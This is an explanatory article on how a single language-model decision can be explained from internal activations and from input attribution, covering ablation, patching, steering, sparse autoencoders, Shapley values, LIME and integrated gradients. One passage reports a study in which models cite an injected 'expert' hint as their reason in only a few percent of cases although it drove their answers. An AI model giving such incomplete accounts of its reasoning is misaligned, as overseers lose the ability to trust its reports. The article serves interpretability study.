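# Explaining a Single AI Decision from the Model's Internal Activity

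## What can be observed while a language model runs

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. When it answers a question, refuses a request or calls an outside tool such as a search engine, its developer may want to know why it did so in that case. The developer can look for the reason in the numbers the network computed between receiving the prompt and producing the output. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that takes this approach. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts it with behavioural methods, which study only a model's inputs and outputs.

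A language model is a computer program, and whoever runs it can save every intermediate number it computes. These numbers are hard to interpret because there are a great many of them and they aren't labeled with what they represent.

### From a prompt to the next token

Nearly all of today's AI assistants use a network design called the transformer. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt "The capital of Italy is" might become five tokens, one per word. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a token covers 3.94 characters of English on average.

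Every token in the vocabulary has its own row in a large table called the embedding matrix. Each row is a vector, or list of numbers (8,192 of them in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model). The model looks up the rows for the five tokens, and these become the starting values of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Layers pass results to one another through it, and it does no processing of its own.

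The first of a layer's two parts, attention, moves information between positions. It consists of many attention heads that work in parallel. At the position of "is", each head computes a weight for every position up to and including that one, and the weights add up to one. The head multiplies the vector at "is" by one matrix to get a "query" and the vector at each position by another to get a "key", then bases the weights on how well each key matches the query. It multiplies the vectors by further matrices, averages the results using the weights, and adds the outcome to the vector at "is". A head that puts most of its weight on "Italy" therefore carries information about Italy to the last position, where the model predicts the next word.

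The second part is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to that list, and multiplies the result by another matrix to get back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons. With x for the residual vector at one position, and leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, one layer does this:

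x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Both steps are additions, so the vector that leaves the last layer equals the original embedding plus everything the heads and MLPs added along the way. The model multiplies this vector, at the last position, by an unembedding matrix to get one logit, or score, for each token in the vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out that because this last step is a matrix multiplication, the logit for "Rome" splits into a sum, with one term for each head, each MLP and the embedding. Each term covers only a direct contribution. If a head in layer 10 matters mostly through what layer 40 does with its output, the sum counts that effect under layer 40.

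The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 14 for "Rome", 11 for "Milan" and 10 for "the". Their probabilities would be 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the network again for the next one. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax is applied, so at a temperature of 2 the probability of "Rome" drops to 73.6%.

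The activity inside the network explains the probability of each possible next word, but not which word is then drawn at random. If "Milan" is drawn with a probability of 4.7%, nothing in that activity explains why it was chosen over "Rome" that time.

The same loop produces refusals and tool calls. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for one of the company's application programming interfaces (APIs, which let other companies' software use its models), describes a tool call as a function name plus arguments that the model generates in JSON, a standard data format. OpenAI warns that the JSON is not always valid, as one would expect when a model writes it token by token. Some causes of an output lie outside the network. One API setting forces the model to call a tool, and another adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of a chosen token, which at the extremes bans or guarantees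 that token. A developer puzzled by a tool call should check these settings first.

### Fixed weights, changing activations

Training sets a language model's parameters, also called weights, and they stay the same while the model answers. The matrices in the walk-through above are made up of these parameters, and the same 70 billion of them produce "Rome" for the prompt about Italy and "Paris" for the one about France. The model can refer to earlier messages in a long conversation because they are included in its input, not because its parameters have changed.

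While a model runs, its weights stay fixed, but its activations change with every prompt and token. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input. They include the residual vectors, the neuron values, the logits and the attention weights, which are activations rather than parameters despite their name. Observing how a model makes a decision therefore means recording its activations and interpreting them in light of its weights.

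Explaining a decision requires both the weights and the activations. The weights are the same for every prompt, so they can't show what happened on a particular one. The activations differ between prompts, but interpreting them requires the weights, which determine what the next layer does with them. For example, a developer can multiply the residual vector at "Italy" after layer 20 by the key matrix of a head in layer 21 and work out how strongly that head will attend to "Italy" from the end of the sentence.

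### Counting the values

A model with 70 billion parameters might have 80 layers and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide. Saving the residual vector once per layer gives 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 values for each token. A prompt of 1,000 tokens, a little over a page of English, gives about 655 million values, or 1.3 gigabytes at two bytes per value.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 80 layers and a width of 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives the same figures for the model's successor, Llama 3.1.

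The count is also low because it leaves out everything computed within a layer. Each of Llama's MLPs has an inner list of 28,672 values, which adds about 2.3 million values per token across the 80 layers. Each layer also has 64 attention heads, or 5,120 in all. For a 1,000-token text, each head computes 500,500 attention weights, one for each pairing of a position with itself or an earlier position, which adds about 2.6 billion numbers across all the heads.

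None of these numbers has a label, and there is no reason to expect a single number in the residual stream, such as the 4,017th, to stand for anything. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole space, make matching adjustments to every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and get a model that behaves identically even though all the coordinates have different values. MLP neurons are, as Ferrando and colleagues put it, more likely to be independently meaningful, because the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately and a rotation would change the result. Even so, a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

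### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers look for a better unit than the single number, called a feature. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to something a person can name. A direction is a list of 8,192 numbers. Researchers measure how strongly it is present by multiplying it with the residual vector entry by entry and adding up the products. A direction that gave a large total at "Italy", "Tuscany" and "Rome", and a total near zero at "Tuesday", would be a candidate for an Italy feature. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to causally affect what the model does with the concept.

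Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) begins with a simpler arrangement, an imagined image classifier with one feature per neuron, in which one neuron fires only for the colour red and another only for a left-facing curve.

Three arrows of length one, drawn in a plane 120 degrees apart, can each represent a feature. When only the first feature is active, measuring along its own arrow gives 1 and measuring along either of the others gives −0.5. A function that turns negative numbers into zero removes these false readings, so two dimensions can carry three features. When the first and second are active together, however, each measures 0.5 instead of 1. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes this tradeoff, in which sparse features, meaning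 ones that are seldom active, can share space but create interference that takes nonlinear filtering to remove. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions that are almost perpendicular. Researchers dispute whether superposition matters as much in real language models as many have believed, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train in order to pull overlapping features apart. They train it on activations recorded at one place in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 40. Its encoder converts the recorded vector h into a much longer list z, of perhaps 65,536 entries, nearly all of them zero. Each entry has a learned direction attached, and the decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions whose entries are not zero, each in proportion to its entry. In the basic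 version, training makes this quantity as small as possible on average:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector ĥ. The second is the sum of the sizes of the entries in z, weighted by the constant λ. Training could shrink the second term without making z any sparser, by scaling every entry down and every direction up, so researchers usually hold the directions at length one. A popular variant drops the second term and keeps only the k largest entries, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

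With k at 32, a developer has 32 active features, plus any remaining error, in place of 8,192 anonymous numbers. After training, the features have index numbers but no names, so a person or another language model has to read the texts on which feature 20,113 is most active and propose a label such as "Italy".

### Changing the activations

A recording shows that something was present during the run, but not whether it affected the output. Researchers test this with an intervention. They change some activations but not the weights, let the rest of the run proceed as usual, and compare the output with the original.

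Ablation removes a part of the model, for example by setting the output of a single attention head to zero or to its average over many other prompts. If the logit for "Rome" falls from 14 to 9 when the model reruns the prompt "The capital of Italy is", the head was contributing to that answer on that prompt.

In patching, the new values come from another run. A researcher runs the prompt about France, saves the residual vector at "France" after layer 20, and pastes it over the vector at "Italy" in the first prompt. If the model now answers "Paris", the information about which country to use was at that position and layer. Researchers usually measure the change, for instance by comparing the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris" before and after the patch. If that difference goes from 6 to −5, the patch had an effect of 11. Barez and colleagues also count replacing a part with zero or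 its average as a kind of patching, so the two terms overlap in the literature.

Steering adds a direction to the model's residual vector h. A common way to find a direction for refusal is to average the residual vectors over a set of prompts that the model refuses, then subtract the average over similar prompts that it answers. During a new run, the researcher replaces h with h + αv, where v is this difference and α sets the strength. If the model now refuses a harmless question about Italian cooking, the direction has some influence on refusing.

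### Who can record activations

Everything above requires running the model oneself or having an arrangement with whoever does. The developer of a closed model can record any of the model's internal activity. So can anyone who downloads a model with open weights and has the hardware and a suitable software library, such as TransformerLens, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model fills 140 gigabytes, too much for one of the 80-gigabyte processors on which Meta trained Llama 3.

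An ordinary API customer cannot record a model's internal activity. They have what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access, meaning they can send queries and observe outputs but cannot inspect weights, activations or intermediate computations. They could run the same prompt on an open model and record all of its internal activity, but the recording would describe only the open model.

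*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into finer levels. Grey-box access adds log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities), logits and a limited view of activations. White-box access adds full activations, the ability to change them, and gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to each internal value. Under this scheme, some API customers have slightly more than black-box access, because OpenAI's API can return the log-probabilities of output tokens, though support varies by model. The reasoning text that many models write before they answer, known as chain of thought, counts as black-box even in its raw form, because it consists of generated tokens, like the answer.

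Outside experts whom a company invites to test a model before release often get only black-box access. Charnock and colleagues attribute this partly to security concerns, since even log-probabilities can let an outsider work out a model's hidden width, and fuller access might expose more. They think companies could reduce that risk by offering some grey-box and white-box tools through a controlled API, which would let evaluators analyse the internals while the parameters stay on the developer's servers.

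## What it means to explain one decision

A developer with full access to a model's activations still has to choose which output to explain and what to compare it with. Different choices can lead to different explanations of the same response.

### Choosing the output to explain

The simplest decision is a single token, such as "Rome" after "The capital of Italy is". Most decisions developers care about are longer. A refusal takes a sentence or two. An agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, might write thousands of tokens before it deletes the wrong file.

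One option is to give a whole passage a single score. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the model had a 36% chance of writing it, and the score is the logarithm of 0.36, about −1.02. *DeltaTrace* (2026) scores any span of a response, first with the original prompt and then with some of the prompt's tokens masked. It divides the difference between the two scores among the masked tokens, giving a negative share to any token that made the span less likely.

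The response stays fixed in both calculations, which can hide part of the prompt's influence. Suppose a prompt mentions homework, the model writes in its reasoning that the user is probably a child, and it then refuses. If the chosen span covers only the refusal, masking "homework" leaves the sentence about the child in place, so the score may barely change.

Another option is to look for the token at which a long response went wrong. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried this on failures from four benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Four language models each proposed the first token that left a correct path, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two agreed. The researchers then looked for an alternative token that would put the response back on a correct path. They found a clear pair of wrong and corrective tokens for 41%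 of failures on maths problems, but for only 17% on a benchmark of agent tasks, whose inputs averaged more than 12,000 tokens. The models being studied had only 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and some may have been too weak to recover from any single correction. Still, a developer can't count on finding one token that made a long run fail.

### Why one output rather than another

Most useful questions about a decision are contrastive, meaning that they compare what happened with a particular alternative. A developer who asks why a model refused usually wants to know why it refused rather than answered. With one token standing for each option, the quantity to explain is a difference of two logits:

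Δℓ = ℓ(refuse) − ℓ(answer) = h · (u_refuse − u_answer)

Here h is the final residual vector at the position where the model chooses, and each u holds the unembedding weights for one token. At a temperature of 1, the refusal token is e^Δℓ times as likely as the other token. A difference of 1 makes it about 2.7 times as likely, and a difference of 3 makes it about 20 times as likely. Tan and colleagues analysed only pairs that differed by more than 1, partly because running a model at a different numerical precision can shift its logits by about 0.5.

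The difference between two logits is a better target than a single logit, because adding the same amount to every logit changes no probabilities. The explanation also depends on which alternative the answer is compared with. In the example about Italy, the logits were 14 for "Rome", 11 for "Milan" and 10 for "the". Suppose one attention head adds 5 to both "Rome" and "Milan" and nothing to "the". That head more than accounts for the gap of 4 between "Rome" and "the", but contributes nothing to the gap of 3 between "Rome" and "Milan". It explains why the model named an Italian city, but not why it named Rome rather than Milan.

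Comparing two tokens at the first word would miss the decision between "I can't help with that" and "I can certainly help", because both begin with "I". A refusal can also begin with "Sorry" or "Unfortunately", so a developer may need to add up the probabilities of several openings for both refusing and helping.

### Abilities, predictions and justifications

An explanation of one output concerns a single run of the model, whereas research on a general ability usually averages over many runs. Suppose ablating a head lowers a logit difference by 4 on half of a set of prompts and has no effect on the other half. The average effect is 2, which isn't the effect on any of the prompts. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses a real case in which a small model, Pythia 70M, continues a numbered list with "4". Earlier researchers had found two mechanisms behind this ability,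 one that promotes the next item in any ordered sequence and one that copies patterns from earlier in the text. A developer who knows that both exist still doesn't know how much each contributed to one particular "4".

Explaining a decision is also different from predicting one. Anyone who has watched an assistant refuse a hundred requests for malware can predict that it will refuse the next one, without knowing anything about its activations. And a correct explanation of one refusal may not be much help in predicting the next, if a slightly different request activates different parts of the network.

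A justification gives reasons for thinking that an output is right, whether or not those reasons helped to produce it. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence claiming that an expert had picked a certain wrong option. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested cited the sentence as a reason in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%. Most of these explanations left out a cause that the experimenter knew was present.

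### Tests of an explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Roughly, such an explanation is about the network itself, refers to things that exist inside it, traces causes and effects, and could turn out to be wrong. Researchers need tests that would show when an explanation is wrong, and six properties come up most often.

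**Faithfulness** is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model did, regardless of how plausible it sounds. Researchers usually check it with interventions, but an intervention can change the output for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Eftekharizadeh warns against conflating four claims: that information is present in the activations, that a method attributes the output to it, that disturbing it changes the output, and that the model uses it. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that tracked which option the "expert" had chosen, and changing the activations along it had a much larger effect than changing them along a random direction. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76% of that effect. Only the excess over such a control counts as evidence for the explanation. For example, if removing the real direction lowers a score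 by 10 and removing the scrambled-label direction lowers it by 7, only the difference of 3 counts.

**Completeness** is the share of the influence on an output that an explanation accounts for. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose design splits every logit exactly into contributions from known concepts (those a person can name), unknown concepts and a residual. If these contributed 6, 3 and 1 to a logit of 10, the known concepts would account for only 60% of it, even though the split is exact.

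**Necessity** and **sufficiency** concern the parts that an explanation names. A part is necessary if the output would have been different without it, and sufficient if it can produce the output while the other parts are disabled. Barez and colleagues turn both ideas into scores. For a set of parts S, a single prompt and a measure M, such as the logit difference between refusing and answering, they become:

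necessity = 1 − M(without S) / M(original)

sufficiency = M(with only S) / M(original)

Suppose refusing leads by 6. Ablating one head reduces the lead to 2, and ablating everything except that head reduces it to 3. The head then has a necessity of 4/6, or 0.67, and a sufficiency of 3/6, or 0.5. Both scores depend on what the researcher replaces the ablated activations with, such as zeros or averages.

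Even when each step in an explanation is necessary for the next, the first may not be necessary for the last. Mueller illustrates this with a philosopher's example about a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Someone who traces an output back through five layers therefore has to test the whole chain as well as each step.

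**Simplicity** favours explanations with fewer parts, and it often conflicts with completeness. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) judges mechanistic explanations using ideas from the philosophy of science, where simplicity is a traditional virtue of theories. In the numbered-list case, the original explanation contained a feature for "the next item" with nothing leading into it. Mueller looked for the features that fed it and found others, including ones for particular numbers and for increasing sequences. The search also turned up a feature that responds to numbers in citations, which made the explanation longer but probably not much better. Mueller argues that the right length depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how a model will behave on new inputs needs more of the earlier steps than someone who only wants to edit it.

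**Intelligibility** is whether people can understand an explanation and use it. A list of the exact contributions of 5,120 attention heads could be faithful and complete but still useless.

### The five dimensions of Barez and colleagues

Research groups measure these properties in incompatible ways, and many report results only on examples where their method works well. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues proposed judging every method on five dimensions.

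| Dimension | What it measures | Closest of the six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether importance scores match the measured effects of interventions | Faithfulness |
| Completeness | How much of a behaviour the named parts account for | Completeness |
| Stability | Whether findings survive changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new random seed or a paraphrase | None |
| Causal validity | Whether the named parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | Necessity and sufficiency |
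| Human interpretability | Whether an explanation helps people predict outputs or fix errors | Intelligibility |

Attribution faithfulness is narrower than faithfulness because it concerns only the numbers in an explanation, not the words attached to them. If a method gives a head a score of 3 and ablating the head lowers the logit difference by 5, the method has an error of 2. A method could measure a feature's effect perfectly even if the feature is labeled "Italy" but responds to all of southern Europe.

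For methods that rebuild activations, such as sparse autoencoders, one measure of completeness is how much of the model's performance the rebuilt activations preserve. Suppose a model's average prediction error, or loss, is 2.0 normally, 5.0 when a layer's activations are set to zero, and 2.3 when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. Setting the activations to zero adds 3.0 to the loss, and using the rebuilt ones instead avoids 2.7 of that increase, or 90%.

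Specificity separates parts that mainly affect the target behaviour from parts that the model needs for many behaviours. Ablating a head that the model needs for any fluent text will also stop the model from refusing, so the head passes the necessity test even though it isn't specific to refusal. To measure specificity, Barez and colleagues divide a part's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and on several others. A head with an effect of 4 on refusals and 0.5 each on translation and arithmetic scores 4 out of 5, or 0.8.

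The framework has no separate dimension for simplicity, although it mentions the trade-off between how sparse a circuit is and how much it explains. This seems like a gap, since a method could make its explanations more complete just by naming more parts.

Most of the measures also average over many prompts, so they need adapting for a single decision. One measure correlates importance scores with intervention effects across prompts. A single prompt gives only one pair of numbers for each part of the model, so a developer would have to compute the correlation across many parts instead. Results from paraphrases are harder to interpret, because each paraphrase is a separate run and the correct explanation may differ between runs. Barez and colleagues describe the framework as a starting point and acknowledge that its thresholds are somewhat arbitrary and that testing all five dimensions takes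 substantial resources.

### When either of two causes is enough

Some decisions have more than one sufficient cause, which philosophers call overdetermination. Imagine a chatbot whose operator has banned chemistry questions, and a user who asks it how to make a nerve agent. Path A in the network responds to the dangerous request and path B to the operator's ban. Let a and b equal 1 when a path is active and 0 when it isn't, and suppose that refusing leads answering by

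Δℓ = 4 × min(a + b, 1)

An MLP can compute this with two neurons that turn negative numbers into zero, because min(a + b, 1) equals max(a + b, 0) − max(a + b − 1, 0) for these values. With both paths active, the lead is 4 and refusing is about 55 times as likely as answering. The lead stays at 4 if a researcher ablates just one path, but ablating both lowers it to 0, which makes refusing and answering equally likely.

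| Proposed cause of the refusal | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0 | 1 |
| Path B | 0 | 1 |
| Both paths together | 1 | 1 |

Each path fails the necessity test on its own, although both seem to be causes. Mueller traces the problem to the counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973. On this view, an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without the cause. Lewis later noted that something can be a cause without meeting this condition, but most interpretability experiments still remove one part at a time and look for a change.

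Attribution faithfulness is even more misleading here. A method that splits the credit evenly gives each path 2, and these scores add up to the full lead of 4. But ablating either path alone has no effect, so the method has an error of 2 for each path. A method that gives both paths zero has no error, even though it misses everything that mattered. Gradients also give both paths zero, because slightly weakening one path leaves the minimum at 1.

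The sufficiency test detects both paths, but it doesn't settle whether to say "A caused the refusal" or "B caused the refusal". Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either, because each is short and reproduces the whole lead. Either path was enough, and finding this out requires testing all four combinations of the two paths on and off. That is easy with two paths, but a model with 5,120 attention heads has about 13 million pairs of heads and 22 billion groups of three.

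A sufficiency test can also pick out a part that did nothing. Suppose path B is a backup that switches on when A is off, so that b = 1 − a. In the original run, A is active, B is inactive and the lead is 4. If a researcher ablates A, B takes over and the lead stays at 4. A again looks unnecessary, and B gets a perfect sufficiency score even though it didn't contribute to the refusal. The researcher can catch this by recording B's activation in the original run and holding it at that value while ablating A. The lead then drops to 0, which identifies A as the cause. Researchers have found such backups in real language models, so a single ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that a part didn't matter.

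### Explanations for developers, auditors and affected people

A developer fixing a fault needs to find something they can change. If the chatbot wrongly refuses a question about table salt, and either of two paths is enough to cause the refusal, the developer has to know about both, because repairing only one would leave the fault in place. An auditor cares more about whether the fault is common and whether the developer's account of it is reliable, so stability, specificity and proper controls matter more than the details of one run. A person whose loan application a bank has rejected needs to know which facts about them affected the decision, and whether any were wrong.

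European courts have started to define what that person can demand. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on its Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling, describes a customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. According to datenrecht.ch, a website on data protection law, the judgment also rejects a detailed description of every step, because neither that nor the algorithm would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a contrastive explanation.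 If a company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

A recording of every activation would not meet this standard. A bank could come closer by changing the applicant's income in the input and rerunning the system, without looking inside it. But the court's test also includes a form of faithfulness, because the words "actually applied" rule out a plausible story that doesn't match what the system did.

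The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation of some decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI system. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. Someone who believes such a decision has significantly harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. Article 86 does not require an account of the system's internal activity.

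Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it may have little practical effect before the end of 2027. Under a July 2026 amendment, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

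## Explanations from the prompt and the model's own words

One of the simplest ways to explain a model's decision is to change the input and see how the output changes. For example, a bank can change an applicant's income and rerun its credit model. A developer can do the same with a language model by removing parts of the prompt. The developer can also ask the model for its reasons. Both approaches are cheap and usually work through an ordinary API, because they don't require recording the model's activations.

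### Leaving out one part at a time

Input attribution scores each part of a prompt for its influence on the output. Suppose a chatbot's operator adds the rule "Don't give medical advice", and a user writes "I'm a nurse. How much ibuprofen can a child take?" The chatbot refuses. The prompt has three segments: the rule, the question and the remark about being a nurse. A developer runs the model on every combination of these segments and records the logit for refusing minus the logit for answering.

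| Segments present | Lead of refusing |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Rule | 1 |
| Question | 2 |
| Nurse | 0 |
| Rule and question | 7 |
| Rule and nurse | 1 |
| Question and nurse | 0 |
| All three | 5 |

The leave-one-out method scores each segment of the prompt by how much the lead drops when that segment is removed. Without the rule, the lead drops from 5 to 0, so the rule scores 5. The question scores 4. Without the remark about nursing, the lead rises to 7, so that remark scores −2. The scores add up to 7 although the lead is only 5, because most of the effect of the rule and the question requires both, and the method counts this shared effect once for each. When either of two causes is enough on its own, as with the request for a nerve agent and the ban on chemistry, the method undercounts instead and gives both a score of zero.

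### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid both problems by averaging over every order in which the segments could be added. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the segments and the winnings are the lead. For each order, the developer starts with an empty prompt, adds the segments one by one, and credits each with the resulting change in the lead.

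| Order of arrival | Rule | Question | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, question, nurse | 1 | 6 | −2 |
| Rule, nurse, question | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Question, rule, nurse | 5 | 2 | −2 |
| Question, nurse, rule | 5 | 2 | −2 |
| Nurse, rule, question | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Nurse, question, rule | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **3** | **3** | **−1** |

The averages add up to 5, the lead on the full prompt. For n segments, with v(S) for the lead when only the segments in S are present, the Shapley value of segment i is

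φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the segments in S arrive before i.

The formula needs v for every possible set of segments, and each set takes a call to the model. Each added segment doubles the number of calls, because every existing combination can occur with or without it. Three segments take 8 calls, 10 take 1,024 and 20 take 1,048,576. A one-page prompt might have 20 sentences, and splitting it into words would require too many calls to calculate an exact answer.

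*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) popularized Shapley values in machine learning with a method called SHAP. The paper showed that, within a broad class of methods whose scores add up, only one solution has a certain set of desirable properties. In practice, software estimates the values from a sample of combinations.

The developer also has to decide how to represent an absent segment. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe three common replacements: a fixed value, values drawn at random from other inputs, or values that are likely given the remaining parts. In the prompt "The capital of Italy is", these might mean replacing "Italy" with a blank, a random word such as "Tuesday", or another country. Each choice measures something different and can give different Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey conclude that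 every attribution method makes such assumptions, and that researchers should report them alongside the scores.

### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME, which Ribeiro and Singh (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one near a single input. The developer removes random groups of segments, records the score each time, and looks for the weights w that minimise

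Σₖ π(zₖ) × (w₀ + w · zₖ − v(zₖ))² + λR(w)

Each zₖ is a list with a 1 for every segment present and a 0 for every segment removed. The function π gives more weight to prompts close to the original, and R penalises complicated explanations. The fitted weights are the attributions.

Fitting the formula to all eight prompts in the nurse example, with equal weights and no penalty, gives scores of 3, 3 and −1, the same as the Shapley values. The two methods usually give different scores, though a particular choice of π makes the regression return Shapley values exactly. A list of separate scores can't show that two segments reinforce each other. The formula adds the separate effects and predicts a lead of 5.5 for the rule and the question together, but the real lead is 7.

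Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), does require access to the model's internals. It adds up gradients (the output's sensitivity to each input value) along a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as embeddings filled with zeros, to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The chatbot with two sufficient reasons to refuse shows why the path matters. In that example, the lead was 4 × min(a + b, 1), and the ordinary gradient was zero for both causes. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for each cause is 4 in the first half and 0 in the second. Each cause therefore gets a score of 4 × ½ = 2, and the two scores add up to the full lead of 4.

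Software approximates the integral with a limited number of steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass through the network. For text, the points along the line are blends of embeddings that don't correspond to any words, so the method relies partly on how the model behaves on inputs it would never receive.

### What attribution scores can't reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that for a class of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients, a feature's large positive score can be useless for predicting whether increasing that feature would increase the output.

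The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone.

The proof also makes two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary within some range around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the possible models must include ones that behave in any chosen way near the input and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

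Now suppose a user wants to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as an output that rises with a feature and one that falls. The user sees only the attribution scores. Let p be the probability of recognising a rising model and q the probability of recognising a falling one, each in the worst case. Then

p + q ≤ 1

Flipping a coin already achieves p = q = 0.5, so without further assumptions the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

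A model with one feature shows how this happens. Suppose the output is 0 at the baseline, where the feature is 0, and 1 at the input, where the feature is 1. Completeness requires the feature's score to be 1, whether the output climbs steadily between those points or rises to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. In the second case, increasing the feature slightly from 1 would probably lower the output.

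This is a worst-case result that might not hold for real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on networks trained on standard datasets of tables and images. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on two practical tasks: deciding whether to raise or lower a feature, and finding features that had little effect on the output. Simpler methods, including plain gradients and LIME, sometimes did better on tables, but no method did much better than chance on images.

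Despite the theorem, attribution works for linear models, a gradient correctly describes the effect of a small enough change, and repeated queries work if the user first decides exactly what to ask. The proof concerns features that can take many values, so it doesn't directly cover a prompt segment that is either present or absent, but the nurse example has a similar problem. The rule's Shapley value is 3, yet deleting the rule lowers the lead by 5 and leaves refusing and answering equally likely. A developer who wants to know what would happen without the rule should run the prompt without it.

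### Long prompts and expensive models

Methods that need thousands of calls for each explanation were designed for small classifiers. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adapts them to models that read long documents and write text. Its system, MExGen, first turns a written response into a number. If the model's probabilities are available, MExGen uses the average log-probability of the original response's tokens. Otherwise, it generates a new response to each altered prompt and measures its similarity to the original, for example with BERTScore, which compares texts using another language model.

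MExGen saves calls by starting with large units. It scores whole sentences, then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words. It also limits the number of altered prompts, often to 5 or 10 per unit. For a document of 20 sentences with 15 words each, 10 prompts per unit means 200 calls at the sentence level. Splitting the top two sentences into words leaves 48 units, which take another 480 calls. Scoring all 300 words from the start would take 3,000 calls.

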